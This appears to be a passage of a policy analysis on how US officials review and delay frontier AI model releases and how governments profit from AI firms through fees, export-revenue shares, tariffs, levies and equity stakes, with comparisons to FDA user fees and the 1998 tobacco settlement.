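The security case supports testing before release more strongly than it supports the way officials acted in June. A company that has 90 minutes to respond cannot show that the evidence is wrong. The framework's reported exclusion of open-weight models is also hard to justify on security grounds, because nobody can recall those models after release. Nolan notes that the exclusion leaves out the models that worry Washington most, from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. But those companies would be unlikely to submit their models to the NSA even if invited.

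### Who gained

Anthropic lost 18 days of sales of its newest models while preparing to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI lost nearly two weeks of broad sales. Both companies objected. Their losses and objections are evidence against the idea that leading developers arranged the controls for their own benefit.

The developers' presence at the August meeting is weaker evidence of their motives than it may seem. Once the government had shown that it could take a model off the market, a developer had good reason to help design a more predictable process, even if it would have preferred no process at all. Anthropic had said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set by statute, but it agreed to a secret process that was not set by statute.

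The process could still favour the companies that officials briefed. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that secrecy helps the largest developers because they know the rules and their smaller competitors do not. Officials largely left smaller and open-source firms out of the briefings, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). Companies that don't know what review involves may decide not to volunteer, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues) warns that firms that stay out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners.

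Smaller developers told Nolan they feared that customers would come to prefer "government-approved" closed models. In the example market, a firm that loses 30 days of sales to a review has 335 days left in the year to make up for them, so it earns more over the year if the label raises its daily earnings before fixed costs by more than about 9%. An incumbent that can sell an older model during the review needs a smaller increase. It is unknown whether hospitals, banks or other customers will pay more for a reviewed model, and they may not learn which models officials have reviewed.

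Exclusion helps developers of open-weight models catch up, because they can release a model without waiting a month, but it may also leave them no way to obtain the government's approval if customers start asking for it. Faster release probably matters more for routine work, where buyers care mainly about price, and approval for hospitals and banks, where a mistake can have serious consequences. Gioino (2026), in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*, reports Senate Democrats' complaint that unclear American policy was also pushing companies towards cheap Chinese models.

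Some of the clearest winners were the customers on the approved lists, which could use the best models while their competitors waited. A security firm with Mythos 5 could offer to find weaknesses that a firm without it would miss, and could win long contracts in those few weeks.

The June episode also showed that one company's report could lead officials to restrict another company's product. Amazon sells Claude through its cloud service, so it had little to gain from the withdrawal. A direct competitor would have a stronger motive to make such a report, and the target might have only an afternoon to answer it.

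### Why secret criteria can be traded

If the government publishes the conditions for passing a review, a developer that meets them can expect approval. An official who demands more has to explain why, and a court or a journalist can compare the decision with the rule. When the conditions are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a quick approval reflects good test results, a favour or a promise, so an official can offer quick approval at little personal risk.

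In the example market, each of three firms earns about $30 million a day before fixed costs. For a firm with only one model to sell, finishing a review ten days early is worth about $300 million. Even if the official asks for nothing, a developer that doesn't know what will satisfy the reviewers may offer money, an ownership stake, information about its users or softer public criticism.

The Center for American Progress warns that secrecy allows a president to name his own party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other party's, or to delay one developer's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested. The Center does not claim that either has happened.

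Anthropic's promise of computing power for government research shows how hard it is to judge an actual agreement. The promise has a clear security purpose, because testing a frontier model takes a lot of computing. But the computing power is also worth money, and Anthropic promised it as part of a settlement that returned its best models to the market. Nothing public shows that officials made it a condition of their consent. If published rules required the same contribution from every developer, there would be much less reason to ask whether they had.

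Developers also have little protection if a review goes badly. Trump's order creates no right enforceable in court, so a company could not use it to sue if officials kept a model for longer than 30 days. Anthropic's October draft bill would have required the government to persuade a judge before blocking a model, a proposal that is easier to understand after the company's experience in June.

Some secrecy is reasonable. A developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass them, and details of the weaknesses that testers found would help attackers. The coalition that wrote to Trump in September accepted that officials might need to withhold parts of the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). But the government could keep the questions secret and still publish who decides, on what grounds, by what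 date and how a developer can appeal. Publishing these rules would probably also save time, since Stern found that American regulators approved new medical devices faster once they had published objective guidelines.

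## Fees and levies on AI

A government that can block or delay a product can also charge for approving it. Whether the charge is a problem depends on what the company is paying for. A $5 million payment could cover the salaries of the people who test a model, or it could persuade an official to stop delaying the model's release.

### Four kinds of charge

A cost-recovery fee covers a regulator's costs. A tax raises money for general use, and its rate need not depend on those costs. Only companies that break the law pay a penalty. A payment for lifting a restriction buys permission to do something otherwise forbidden, and a company will pay no more than that permission is worth to it.

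| Charge | What limits the amount | How officials could raise more | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-recovery fee | The regulator's spending | Spend more | New York's charge on large frontier developers |
| Tax | The rate and the sales it applies to | Encourage sales | The 25% tariff on some AI chips |
| Penalty | The maximum in the law | Find more violations | Up to $3 million for repeated violations of New York's law |
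| Payment for lifting a restriction | The value of the permission | Keep or add restrictions | The 15% share of chip sales to China |

A charge's name doesn't reliably show whether it is a fee or a tax. If a regulator spends $10 million a year and collects $100 million in "fees", most of the money is a tax.

### Payment for dropping a threat

In Stigler's theory, companies pay politicians for rules that help them. Fred McChesney, a lawyer and economist, pointed out in *Rent Extraction and Rent Creation in the Economic Theory of Regulation* (1987) that politicians can also threaten a rule that would hurt a company and accept payment for dropping it. He called this rent extraction. People in California politics called such proposals "milker bills".

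If a legislator proposed a rule that would cost each firm in the example market $1 billion a year, each firm would pay up to that much a year to stop it. Officials could collect much more by threatening to keep a finished model off the market. With three firms and a fixed cost of $8 billion, each firm makes a yearly profit of $3.1 billion. But a firm that has already spent the $8 billion would lose $11.1 billion in earnings if it could not sell its model, so it would pay $10 billion to avoid that. A firm that expected such a demand every year would stop training models, so officials who want the payments to continue have to ask for less than $3.1 billion a year.

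One of McChesney's examples is a 1981 Federal Trade Commission rule that would have required used-car dealers to tell buyers about major defects they knew of. Congress vetoed the rule in 1982. Of the 251 members who voted for the veto and ran for re-election that year, 89% received money from the car dealers' association, compared with 22% of those who voted against the veto. The association may have supported politicians who already agreed with it, although 66 of the members it funded had received nothing from it in the previous election.

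Rent extraction is hard to prove because no rule is passed when the threat works. A bill that fails after its targets donate looks much like one that never had enough votes. The $100 million that AI investors and executives put into political committees in 2025 could have been meant to buy favourable rules, avoid harmful ones, or support candidates they liked anyway.

### What the 85-country study can show

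To test the tollbooth view, Djankov and colleagues imagined one standard company opening in the largest city of each of 85 countries. They used official documents and reports from local law firms to list every required step, the official fees and the minimum time. On average, opening the company took 10 steps and 47 business days, and the fees came to 47% of a year's income per person. It took 62 business days and cost $3,946 in Italy, but took two days and cost $280 in Canada.

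The reported link between strict entry rules and corruption comes from a single year of data, so it can't show which came first. Weak courts could also cause both, by leading governments to rely on advance permission and letting bribery go unpunished. The researchers adjusted for income, but no adjustment can account for every such cause. The corruption scores also come largely from surveys of people's impressions.

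*License to Sell* (2011), a study of Mexico by the economist Miriam Bruhn, avoids some of these problems by comparing cities that simplified business registration at different times. The reform raised the number of registered businesses by 5% and lowered the income of existing businesses by about 3%. This is better evidence that entry rules protect existing businesses than that officials create the rules to collect money.

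The tollbooth view is also more about discretion than fees, because bribes go to the person who can refuse the permit, while official fees go to the government. A high official fee by itself is therefore not a sign of a tollbooth.

### New York's charge on large developers

The payment that New York's RAISE Act requires from large frontier developers is a cost-recovery fee. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the state's Department of Financial Services divides "the operating expenses, including all direct and indirect costs" of its oversight office among these developers in pro rata shares. If B is the office's yearly cost of administering the law, a developer pays

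B × (its measure of size) / (the total for all large developers)

The statute doesn't define the measure of size or cap B. The state does not seem to have published a rule on the shares or a budget for this work. The office, known as DIGIT, is still small. In *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, Spangler (2026) reported the appointment of a deputy director in September, about three months before enforcement was due to begin.

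Suppose the office has 50 staff who cost $200,000 each, including overheads, so B is $10 million. Suppose also that seven companies are covered, including an established AI developer with $40 billion in revenue and a newcomer with $600 million. Together, the seven earn $100 billion from AI models and $1.6 trillion from everything they and their affiliates sell.

| How the state could divide the cost | Established developer pays | Newcomer pays |
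|---|---|---|
| Equally | $1.43 million | $1.43 million |
| By revenue from models | $4 million | $60,000 |
| By total revenue, including affiliates | $250,000 | $3,750 |

If developers split the bill equally, the newcomer would pay 0.24% of its revenue, about 67 times the established developer's percentage. Splitting it in proportion to total revenue would shift most of it to conglomerates such as Google's parent company. This split would use the same measure the law already uses to decide which developers count as large, though it may seem unfair to the conglomerates.

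None of these amounts would affect competition much. If three firms in the example market split the office's cost equally and F is $11 billion, that cost would have to exceed $333 million a year to drive out the third firm.

Somebody will have to decide how much of DIGIT's shared spending on lawyers, computers and rent counts as a cost of administering the law and can be charged to developers. Asrow (2026), in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*, described DIGIT as a central body for digital safety and the governance of technology, which is a much wider job than overseeing frontier models. Outside money will pay for some related work. According to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), a new research centre that will help the office review developers' safety frameworks has $55 million in donations and capital funding.

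The department that runs the AI charge has long been funded by fees. Its head, Harris (2025), told legislators in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2026 Executive Budget* that charges on regulated companies paid for all of its work. The state also spends some of that money on other programmes related to insurance, including firefighter training, health screening for newborns and free vaccinations for children. These programmes may be worthwhile, but they show how a charge for supervision can end up funding other things. The RAISE Act limits the AI charge to the cost of administering the act, so using it for similar programmes would probably need a new law.

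The department's treatment of cryptocurrency companies suggests what AI developers can expect. It began regulating these companies in 2015 but had no legal power to charge them for its operating costs until legislators granted it in 2022. Blockworks' *NY Wants Crypto Startups To Pay 5 Times Per Year for BitLicense* describes the department's proposal to send each company four quarterly bills and a final one, scaled to the company's size. Scaling AI fees in a similar way would be better for newcomers than dividing the costs equally.

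In Markets Media's *NY aims to collect supervisory costs from virtual currency firms*, Harris said the power to charge would let the department "continue building the team". By early 2025 the department had more than 60 people working on cryptocurrency. Funding a regulator through fees can improve supervision, since the regulator does not have to compete with schools and hospitals for money. It can also let the bill grow with little resistance, because the companies that pay it have no vote on the budget.

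DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) interprets New York's law as letting the state recover unpaid charges. A stronger reason to pay is that a developer with unpaid charges is barred from operating its model in the state.

### What drug companies pay for review

The United States has charged drug companies to review new medicines since Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, an application with clinical data cost about $4.68 million, and one without such data cost half as much. Companies also paid about $442,000 a year for each approved product, up to a limit. Fees now cover roughly two-thirds of what the FDA spends to regulate human medicines.

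A company with no approved product on the market and fewer than 500 employees, including those of its affiliates, can have the fee waived on its first application. The waiver protects new companies while they have no sales, as New York's revenue threshold does for AI developers. A limit based on employee numbers would work badly for AI, though, because a developer with a small staff can spend billions of dollars on computing.

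In return for the fees, the FDA agreed to review most ordinary applications within a set period, now 10 months, and important new treatments within 6. It used the money to hire reviewers. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001.

It is harder to determine whether faster review made medicines less safe. The same auditors found that the FDA later withdrew, for safety reasons, 5.3% of the new drugs approved from 1993 to 2000, compared with 3.1% of those approved in the previous eight years. Only a few drugs account for the difference, which also depends on the years compared.

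*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues, found that under the new system, drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline went on to have serious safety problems more often than drugs it approved at other times. FDA staff disputed some of the data. If the finding is right, the deadline was more to blame than the fee, because companies whose drugs won approval earlier had also paid it.

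*Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), by the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues, estimated that quicker access to medicines saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Even if faster reviews caused all the harm from drugs that were later withdrawn, the loss would have been about 56,000 years. On these figures the fees were clearly worthwhile, although the estimate depends on how much the new drugs helped patients in the months gained by faster review.

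The fees may also make the FDA less independent, because Congress has to renew them every five years and the agency negotiates its targets with the industry before each renewal. An agency that depends on this money cannot easily refuse to discuss faster reviews. Approving a drug brings in no more money than rejecting it, since the company pays when it applies and gets no refund. The fees also affected what the agency worked on. For the first ten years it could spend them only on reviewing new drugs, so it had to use its ordinary budget to monitor drugs already on sale.

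Frontier developers would have a strong reason to accept fees that made reviews faster. In the example market, each of the three firms earns about $30 million a day before fixed costs. A firm with nothing else to sell would therefore recover a $4.68 million fee if the fee shortened its review by four hours. But developers might ask for deadlines in return. A fee law for AI could avoid part of the FDA's problem by letting the regulator extend a review when a test finds something serious, and by using the fees to fund monitoring after release as well as the review itself.

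### A price for selling chips to China

The clearest recent case of the government taking payment to lift a restriction involves AI chips. In spring 2025 the Commerce Department told the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD that they needed licences to sell certain chips to China. In July the administration said it would approve sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip with reduced performance. In August President Trump announced that both companies would give the government 15% of the revenue from selling these chips to China.

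According to Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions*, Trump said openly that he had told Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, to "pay us as a country something, because I'm giving you a release". He first asked for 20%. Some officials, including lawyers, at the bureau that issues the licences learned of the deal from the news, and the licences did not mention it.

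Two laws were obstacles to the 15% payment. One, the Export Control Reform Act, bars the government from charging for the "submission, processing, or consideration of any application for a license". The administration could argue that the 15% was a separate agreement, not a charge for the application. Thea Kendler, who ran export licensing under President Biden, told Export Compliance Daily that the legal authority would be murky even under that argument.

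The Constitution also forbids the federal government to tax exports. The government can charge exporters for a service, but the charge has to reflect their use of it. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not collect a harbour charge of 0.125% of the value of exported cargo, because cargo value was not a reliable measure of how much an exporter used the harbour. A charge of 15% of revenue would be much harder to defend, since checking a licence for $1 billion of chips doesn't cost a thousand times as much as checking one for $1 million.

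A court could rule on this only if somebody sued. Peter Harrell, a former National Security Council official, did not expect Nvidia or AMD to sue because they had "agreed" to pay. Legal limits on payments for lifting a restriction are generally weak in this way, because the company that could challenge the payment usually prefers the deal to the restriction.

Nvidia may never have agreed, however. In its August 2025 quarterly report, the company stated only that officials expected the 15% and had published no regulation requiring it. News Made Clear's *Nvidia lawyer told Congress company would not pay 15% of H20 sales* (2026) relays a report that Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told the administration the company would not pay because the payment had no legal basis.

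The government's 15% share would have been small. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20 chips in the quarter that ended in October 2025, so the share would have been about $7.5 million. AMD reported about $390 million in sales of its equivalent chip to China in the last quarter of 2025, so the share would have been about $59 million. There seems to be no public record that either company paid.

### From a revenue share to a tariff

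In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China a better chip, the H200, and that the United States would receive 25% of the sales. This time the arrangement had a firmer legal basis. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains how two January 2026 measures worked together. A Commerce Department rule let companies apply for licences to sell such chips to China, but only if a laboratory in the United States had tested them. A presidential proclamation then put a 25% tariff on imports of chips in two narrow performance ranges, which match the H200 and AMD's MI325X.

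The chips therefore had to enter the United States on their way to China, and the government could tax them on entry. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes the route as a way to collect the tariff. Chips for American data centres, research, startups and several other domestic uses are exempt, so the tariff falls mainly on chips that will be re-exported. Customs authorities often refund duties on re-exported goods, so the tariff can raise money on these chips only if the government withholds that refund.

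The tariff is formally an import tax, which the Constitution allows, but it closely resembles the 25% share that Trump had announced. A company could argue in court that taxing imports because they will be sent abroad is really taxing exports. Even so, the tariff improves on the August arrangement because its rate and exemptions are public and every importer of the same chip pays the same percentage.

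The tariff raised little or nothing for months, partly because the Chinese government did not want the chips. According to Mayer Brown, Chinese officials reportedly told companies in January not to buy them unless necessary. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) described limited deliveries in August.

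Sales then rose sharply and stopped. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter whose results it announced in November, and expected to sell none in the next. If the tariff applied to the full selling price of all those chips, the government collected $600 million. It would have collected less if Nvidia declared a lower value at the border. The government does not seem to have published a figure. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) noted that the halt raised doubts that the licensing arrangement would last.

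Critics mostly objected to mixing money with security. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a senior Democrat on the House committee on China, argued that if the sales were dangerous, the government should ban them. If each chip does a moderate amount of harm to American security, a tax equal to that harm would partly answer this objection, because it would stop the sales that are worth less than the harm they cause and allow the rest. But the 25% charge depends on a chip's price rather than the harm it does. On a $30,000 chip it comes to $7,500, whether the chip is used to run an online shop or to design weapons.

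Harrell worried that agencies would issue unwise licences "because they want the cash". The sums so far are too small to give the treasury much of a motive, since even $600 million is less than 0.01% of annual federal spending. A president may still value being able to announce a deal, regardless of how much it raises.

The chip case fits McChesney's theory only in part. The government restricted a product, the company asked for relief and the president named a price. But the United States began limiting sales of advanced chips to China in 2022, under a president who asked for no share of the revenue, and there were serious military reasons to do so. The evidence shows that officials tried to sell an exception to the restriction, but not that they created the restriction for that purpose.

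### A levy on revenue in the example market

A government could also tax AI developers directly. Suppose it takes a share t of every firm's revenue in the example market. A firm keeps only (1 − t) of each dollar, so it expands until

(1 − t)(S/Q)(1 − 1/N) = c

This makes the price cN/((N − 1)(1 − t)). Buyers still spend S in total, and after paying the levy and its unit costs each firm has

(1 − t)S/N²

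to cover its fixed cost. N firms can therefore survive if t is no more than 1 − FN²/S. With S at $100 billion and F at $8 billion, three firms survive any levy up to 28%.

| Levy | Firms | Price | Government receives | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1.5c | $0 | $3.1 billion |
| 15% | 3 | 1.76c | $15 billion | $1.4 billion |
| 25% | 3 | 2c | $25 billion | $0.3 billion |
| 30% | 2 | 2.86c | $30 billion | $9.5 billion |

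Raising the levy from 25% to 30% brings in another $5 billion and costs buyers about $35.7 billion, because the third firm leaves and the price jumps. The two remaining firms make three times as much as they did with no levy. Any levy between 28% and about 56% would leave them better off than no levy, so a tax on AI companies can benefit some of the companies that pay it.

If F is $11 billion, a levy of just over 1% drives out the third firm. A 2% levy would then raise $2 billion for the government and cost buyers about $30.8 billion. In May 2025 Amodei suggested a "token tax" of perhaps 3% of the revenue from AI models, which the government would redistribute, and acknowledged that this was against his economic interest. In the model, whether it is against his interest depends on how close the weakest competitor is to leaving. The tax costs each firm about $0.3 billion a year if F is $8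 billion, but if F is $11 billion, it raises each remaining firm's profit from $0.1 billion to $13.3 billion.

A tax on profit would avoid this effect. Under a 30% tax, a firm with a small profit would keep 70% of it and would stay. But leading developers may have no profit to tax. A profit tax would have collected nothing from OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, when it made a loss, while a 3% levy on its revenue would have collected about $300 million.

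A levy also gives a government that comes to depend on the revenue a financial reason to discourage open-weight models. In the earlier example, a task costs $12.00 with a closed model, of which $7.00 pays for tokens, and $13.80 with an open one. If closed developers pay a 25% levy and pass it on in full, the tokens cost $9.33 and the task costs $14.33. The customer then saves money by switching to the open model, and the government loses the revenue. It could recover some by taxing companies that host open models, but not from customers that run downloaded models on their own computers, because there is no sale of tokens to tax.

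### Whether anyone pays for access to a frontier model

By early December 2026, no government was known to have charged a developer or foreign buyer for access to a frontier model. The chip payments are for the hardware that models run on. Many places charge sales tax on AI subscriptions, as they do on other software. When the Commerce Department required a licence for foreigners to use Anthropic's models in June 2026, there were no reports that it asked for money to withdraw the requirement.

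New York's charge will come closest to a levy on AI. From January 2027, paying it will be a condition of operating a frontier model in the state, although the money will cover only the cost of oversight. Anthropic promised to contribute computing power rather than money for government testing.

Charging foreigners for using American models would be harder than charging for chips. Nvidia's chips had to pass through American customs, where the government could collect a tariff, but a model that runs in an American data centre is never imported. The ban on fees for export licences would also apply to models. The constitutional ban on export taxes may not apply, because it refers to exported "articles" and a foreign customer of Anthropic receives only the model's answers. Without a new tax law, the government would have to rely on the developer agreeing to pay, as it tried to do with Nvidia in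 August 2025.

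## Government ownership stakes and the gain from having few sellers

A government can also share in AI companies' profits by owning stakes in them. In 2026 OpenAI, Senator Bernie Sanders and President Trump all proposed some version of this. A stake gives officials a financial interest in companies they regulate, and that interest is worth more when those companies have fewer competitors.

### The proposals

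OpenAI's offer is the most specific. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company proposed giving the government 5% of its shares, worth $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion. Under the proposal, OpenAI would donate the shares to a public wealth fund that would pass gains on to citizens. Other developers, including Anthropic, Google and Meta, would ideally contribute similar stakes. According to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, the talks were very preliminary in July and a deal would probably need an act of Congress.

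Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to take ten times as much, and his plan would be compulsory. His bill, introduced on 18 June, would impose a one-time tax of 50% of a company's stock, payable in shares. According to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales, including any that reach that size later. Seven commissioners would manage the shares and use their votes to block decisions they considered harmful. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5% of the fund each year would give everyone in America more than $1,000. According to Roll Call (2026), a Republican Congress is unlikely to pass the bill. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026)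 notes that companies might also challenge it as unconstitutional.

The yearly payments have no obvious source. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute told Semafor that he expected AI companies to pay no dividends "in any normal sense for a very long time". The fund could instead sell 5% of its shares each year, but the public's stake in each company would then fall from half to a quarter in about 14 years.

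Trump's version is the vaguest. In June he told reporters that a stake could become "a partnership with the American public", and Axios reported that industry supporters of the idea had stakes of 1% to 5% in mind. Semafor reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a kind of sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. In an interview published on 1 October, Trump ruled out nationalising the developers but said of taking shares, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). There was no public sign of an agreement by early December.

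In July an unnamed source told Reuters that Anthropic and the Trump administration had not discussed a government stake in the company, and Anthropic declined to comment, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake*. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes letting people hold stakes in AI companies through accounts like Trump's, which currently allow index funds but not those stakes. Households would own the shares, not the government. Anthropic considers sovereign wealth funds and other ways of sharing ownership only for a future with unprecedented unemployment. The summary of Sanders's bill credits Anthropic with proposing national wealth funds that hold AI stakes, but Anthropic had listed them among ideas it did not necessarily endorse.

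### The Intel precedent

In August 2025 the government acquired 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. It paid with grants that Intel had already won but not yet received, mostly under a 2022 law to support chip manufacturing. The stake is passive, so the government has no seat on Intel's board. By May 2026 the stake was worth more than $50 billion, according to Quartz (2026).

The way Trump got the stake resembles rent extraction. On 7 August he publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his business ties to China. About two weeks later Intel agreed to the deal. Trump, quoted in Quartz, said he asked Tan for 10% "for free", Tan accepted, and he immediately thought he should have asked for more.

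Intel was short of capital and in a weak position to bargain, but leading AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic can raise tens of billions from private investors. The government therefore has little to offer them except goodwill and permission to sell. An investor in both companies told Axios that OpenAI's proposal looked like a "political move" to win the administration's favour.

Intel's success is also weak evidence that such stakes make money, because chip shares rose generally over the same period. But it has clearly encouraged the president. *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI* (Gioino, 2026) cites a count by the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, which found that the administration holds some form of ownership in 20 private companies. These new holdings have no special inspector general or oversight panel. Fortune (2026) points out that Congress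 created both when it set up a rescue fund for banks in 2008.

### An owner that also approves releases

A company's owners profit when its model goes on sale and a rival's does not. If the government owns 5% of one of the three firms in the example market and officials hold back a competitor's only product, each of the other two firms earns about $1.16 billion more a month, and the government's share is $58 million. If officials instead hold back the model of the firm it partly owns, the government loses $46 million a month. The stake therefore gives officials a reason to be too strict with competitors and too lenient with the government's own firm, and the leniency could be more dangerous.

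The timing of OpenAI's offer illustrates this conflict. News of the offer broke on 2 July, when the company could sell GPT-5.6 only to customers that officials had approved. A week later, OpenAI released the model to everyone. However, Altman had been suggesting a government stake since early 2025, long before anyone restricted his models, and no public evidence connects the offer with the release.

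If the government took equal, passive stakes in all the leading developers, it would still have a reason to prefer two sellers to three. Such stakes would remove its reason to prefer OpenAI to Anthropic, keep officials off company boards, and let the public share in the gains whichever company won. But if the government owned 5% of all three firms and held one back for a month, it would lose $46 million on that firm and gain $116 million on the other two. Its net gain of $69 million would be slightly larger than if it owned part of only one company.

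*AI: Brought to You by the Feds?* (2026), from the American Action Forum, a centre-right policy group, makes a related objection about common ownership. An investor with shares in every competitor gains when those companies compete less, and American law already bars one person from serving as a director of two competing companies. Economists disagree about how much passive common ownership matters. In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated that it raised American air fares by 3% to 7%, but Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone re-examined the airlines in 2022 and found no such effect.

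A government fund with broader holdings would gain less from having few AI sellers. Norway's fund, for example, owns small stakes in thousands of companies (Zuckerman, 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*). Many companies in such a fund buy AI, so losses elsewhere offset the fund's gains from high AI prices. Zuckerman worries that an American fund might protect AI companies from regulation and competition, which is more likely if it holds little besides AI shares.

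### How the government's income depends on the number of sellers

In the example market, where each firm has a fixed cost of $8 billion, three firms make a combined yearly profit of $9.3 billion and two make $34 billion. The government's 5 per cent share is $0.47 billion with three firms and $1.7 billion with two, so it gains about $1.2 billion a year when the third firm leaves.

Other ways of collecting money give different results.

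| What the government takes | With three firms | With two firms |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of profit | $0.47 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 50% of profit | $4.7 billion | $17 billion |
| 3% of revenue | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| A charge on each unit sold, equal to 10% of c | $6.1 billion | $4.5 billion |

A levy on revenue brings in the same amount in both cases, because buyers spend $100 billion however many firms there are. If a higher price made buyers spend less in total, the levy would bring in less with two firms, and the government would want the third to stay. A charge per unit brings in less with two firms even in the example market, since they sell 25% fewer units than three. The argument that governments gain from concentration therefore depends on their taking a share of profit.

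The United States already takes a share of AI sellers' profits through its 21% corporate tax, which would collect $5.2 billion more a year from two firms than from three. That is over four times what a 5% stake would add. But companies that buy AI pay the same tax, and buyers lose about $28.8 billion a year when the third firm leaves. If the buyers are all American companies and absorb the whole loss, their tax bills fall by about $6 billion, which is more than the government gains from the sellers. Buyers' losses would not reduce the government's return on a stake in the sellers alone.

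The extra $1.2 billion is also far smaller than what buyers lose. A government would prefer two sellers for this reason only if it valued a dollar of its own about 23 times as much as a dollar held by its citizens. With Sanders's 50% stake, the ratio drops to 2.3, so a larger stake gives the government a stronger incentive to favor fewer sellers. However, a fund that paid its income to the public would return part of the loss.

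Rising share prices may tempt officials more than yearly income does. If a decision about one model raised OpenAI's value by 10%, a 5% stake would gain about $4.3 billion, which a president could announce the same day. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* argues more broadly that a government with such holdings has a financial reason to help the companies grow.

### The 1998 tobacco settlement

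The American states have been in a similar position before. In November 1998, 46 of them settled with the four largest cigarette makers, which they had sued to recover the cost of treating smokers. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to keep paying after that. They also gave up cartoon characters and most outdoor advertising.

The yearly payments rise and fall with the number of cigarettes the companies sell. The economists Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer argued in *The Tobacco Deal* (1998) that such payments were a cigarette tax that smokers would pay, not damages for past conduct. The leading companies raised their wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack on the day they signed.

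A cigarette maker that had not signed owed nothing and could have undercut those that had. To prevent this, the states passed laws requiring such firms to put money into escrow, a locked account, in case a state later won a lawsuit against them. The deposit was about 19 cents a pack in 1999 and was due to rise to 38 cents by 2007, before adjustments for inflation. A firm could get unused deposits back only after 25 years. Small companies that signed within 90 days could keep selling roughly as much as before without paying, but companies founded later had no such allowance.

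The settlement gave the states, which had just sued the industry, a strong reason to pass these laws, because their payments now depended on the market share of the companies that signed. If those companies lost more than two percentage points of the market, and an independent economic firm found that the settlement was a significant cause, the payments could fall by 3% for each point beyond the first two. A loss of seven points would cut payments by 15%. A state that passed the escrow law and enforced it diligently was exempt from the cut.

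The protection worked only in part. Firms outside the settlement had well under 1% of the market in 1997 and about 8% by 2003. Many sold in only a few states and used a clause in the escrow laws to get most of their deposits back early. The states then amended the laws to stop these refunds, and the outsiders' share fell to around 6% by 2006. Higher deposits probably caused the fall, though states were also banning the brands of firms that did not pay. Mergers have since reduced the four original companies to two large ones, but this might have happened without the settlement.

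The states also defended the industry. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers about light cigarettes, and to post a $12 billion bond if it wanted to appeal. The company warned that it might miss its next settlement payment. More than 30 states' attorneys general asked the court to reduce the bond, and the judge did so.

Cigarette importers argued in court that the arrangement was a cartel run by the states. A federal appeals court let their claim go ahead in 2004, but they lost the case in 2010. The public did gain something, since American cigarette sales fell by about a third between 1998 and 2010, probably in part because of higher prices.

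The states had an interest in protecting incumbents because a specific clause tied state income to the incumbents' market share. Officials would have the same interest under a deal in which a few AI developers promised payments and officials promised to stop others from undercutting them, but not under a levy that every developer paid at the same rate.

### Reasons for a government to want more sellers

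Most of a government's other interests in the AI market favour competition. For example, governments buy AI themselves. Suppose a government owns 5% of two of the firms in the example market, and the third firm leaves. The government would lose more as a customer than it gained as an owner if it accounted for more than about 4.3% of all spending. American agencies have already benefited from competition. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year, and Google then offered its own for 47 cents.

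Depending on a single supplier is also dangerous. The Pentagon was able to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk because other developers were available. Countries without a leading developer worry more about this dependence. Britain launched a £500 million fund in 2026 to support its own AI startups and rely less on foreign AI, according to the Congressional Research Service.

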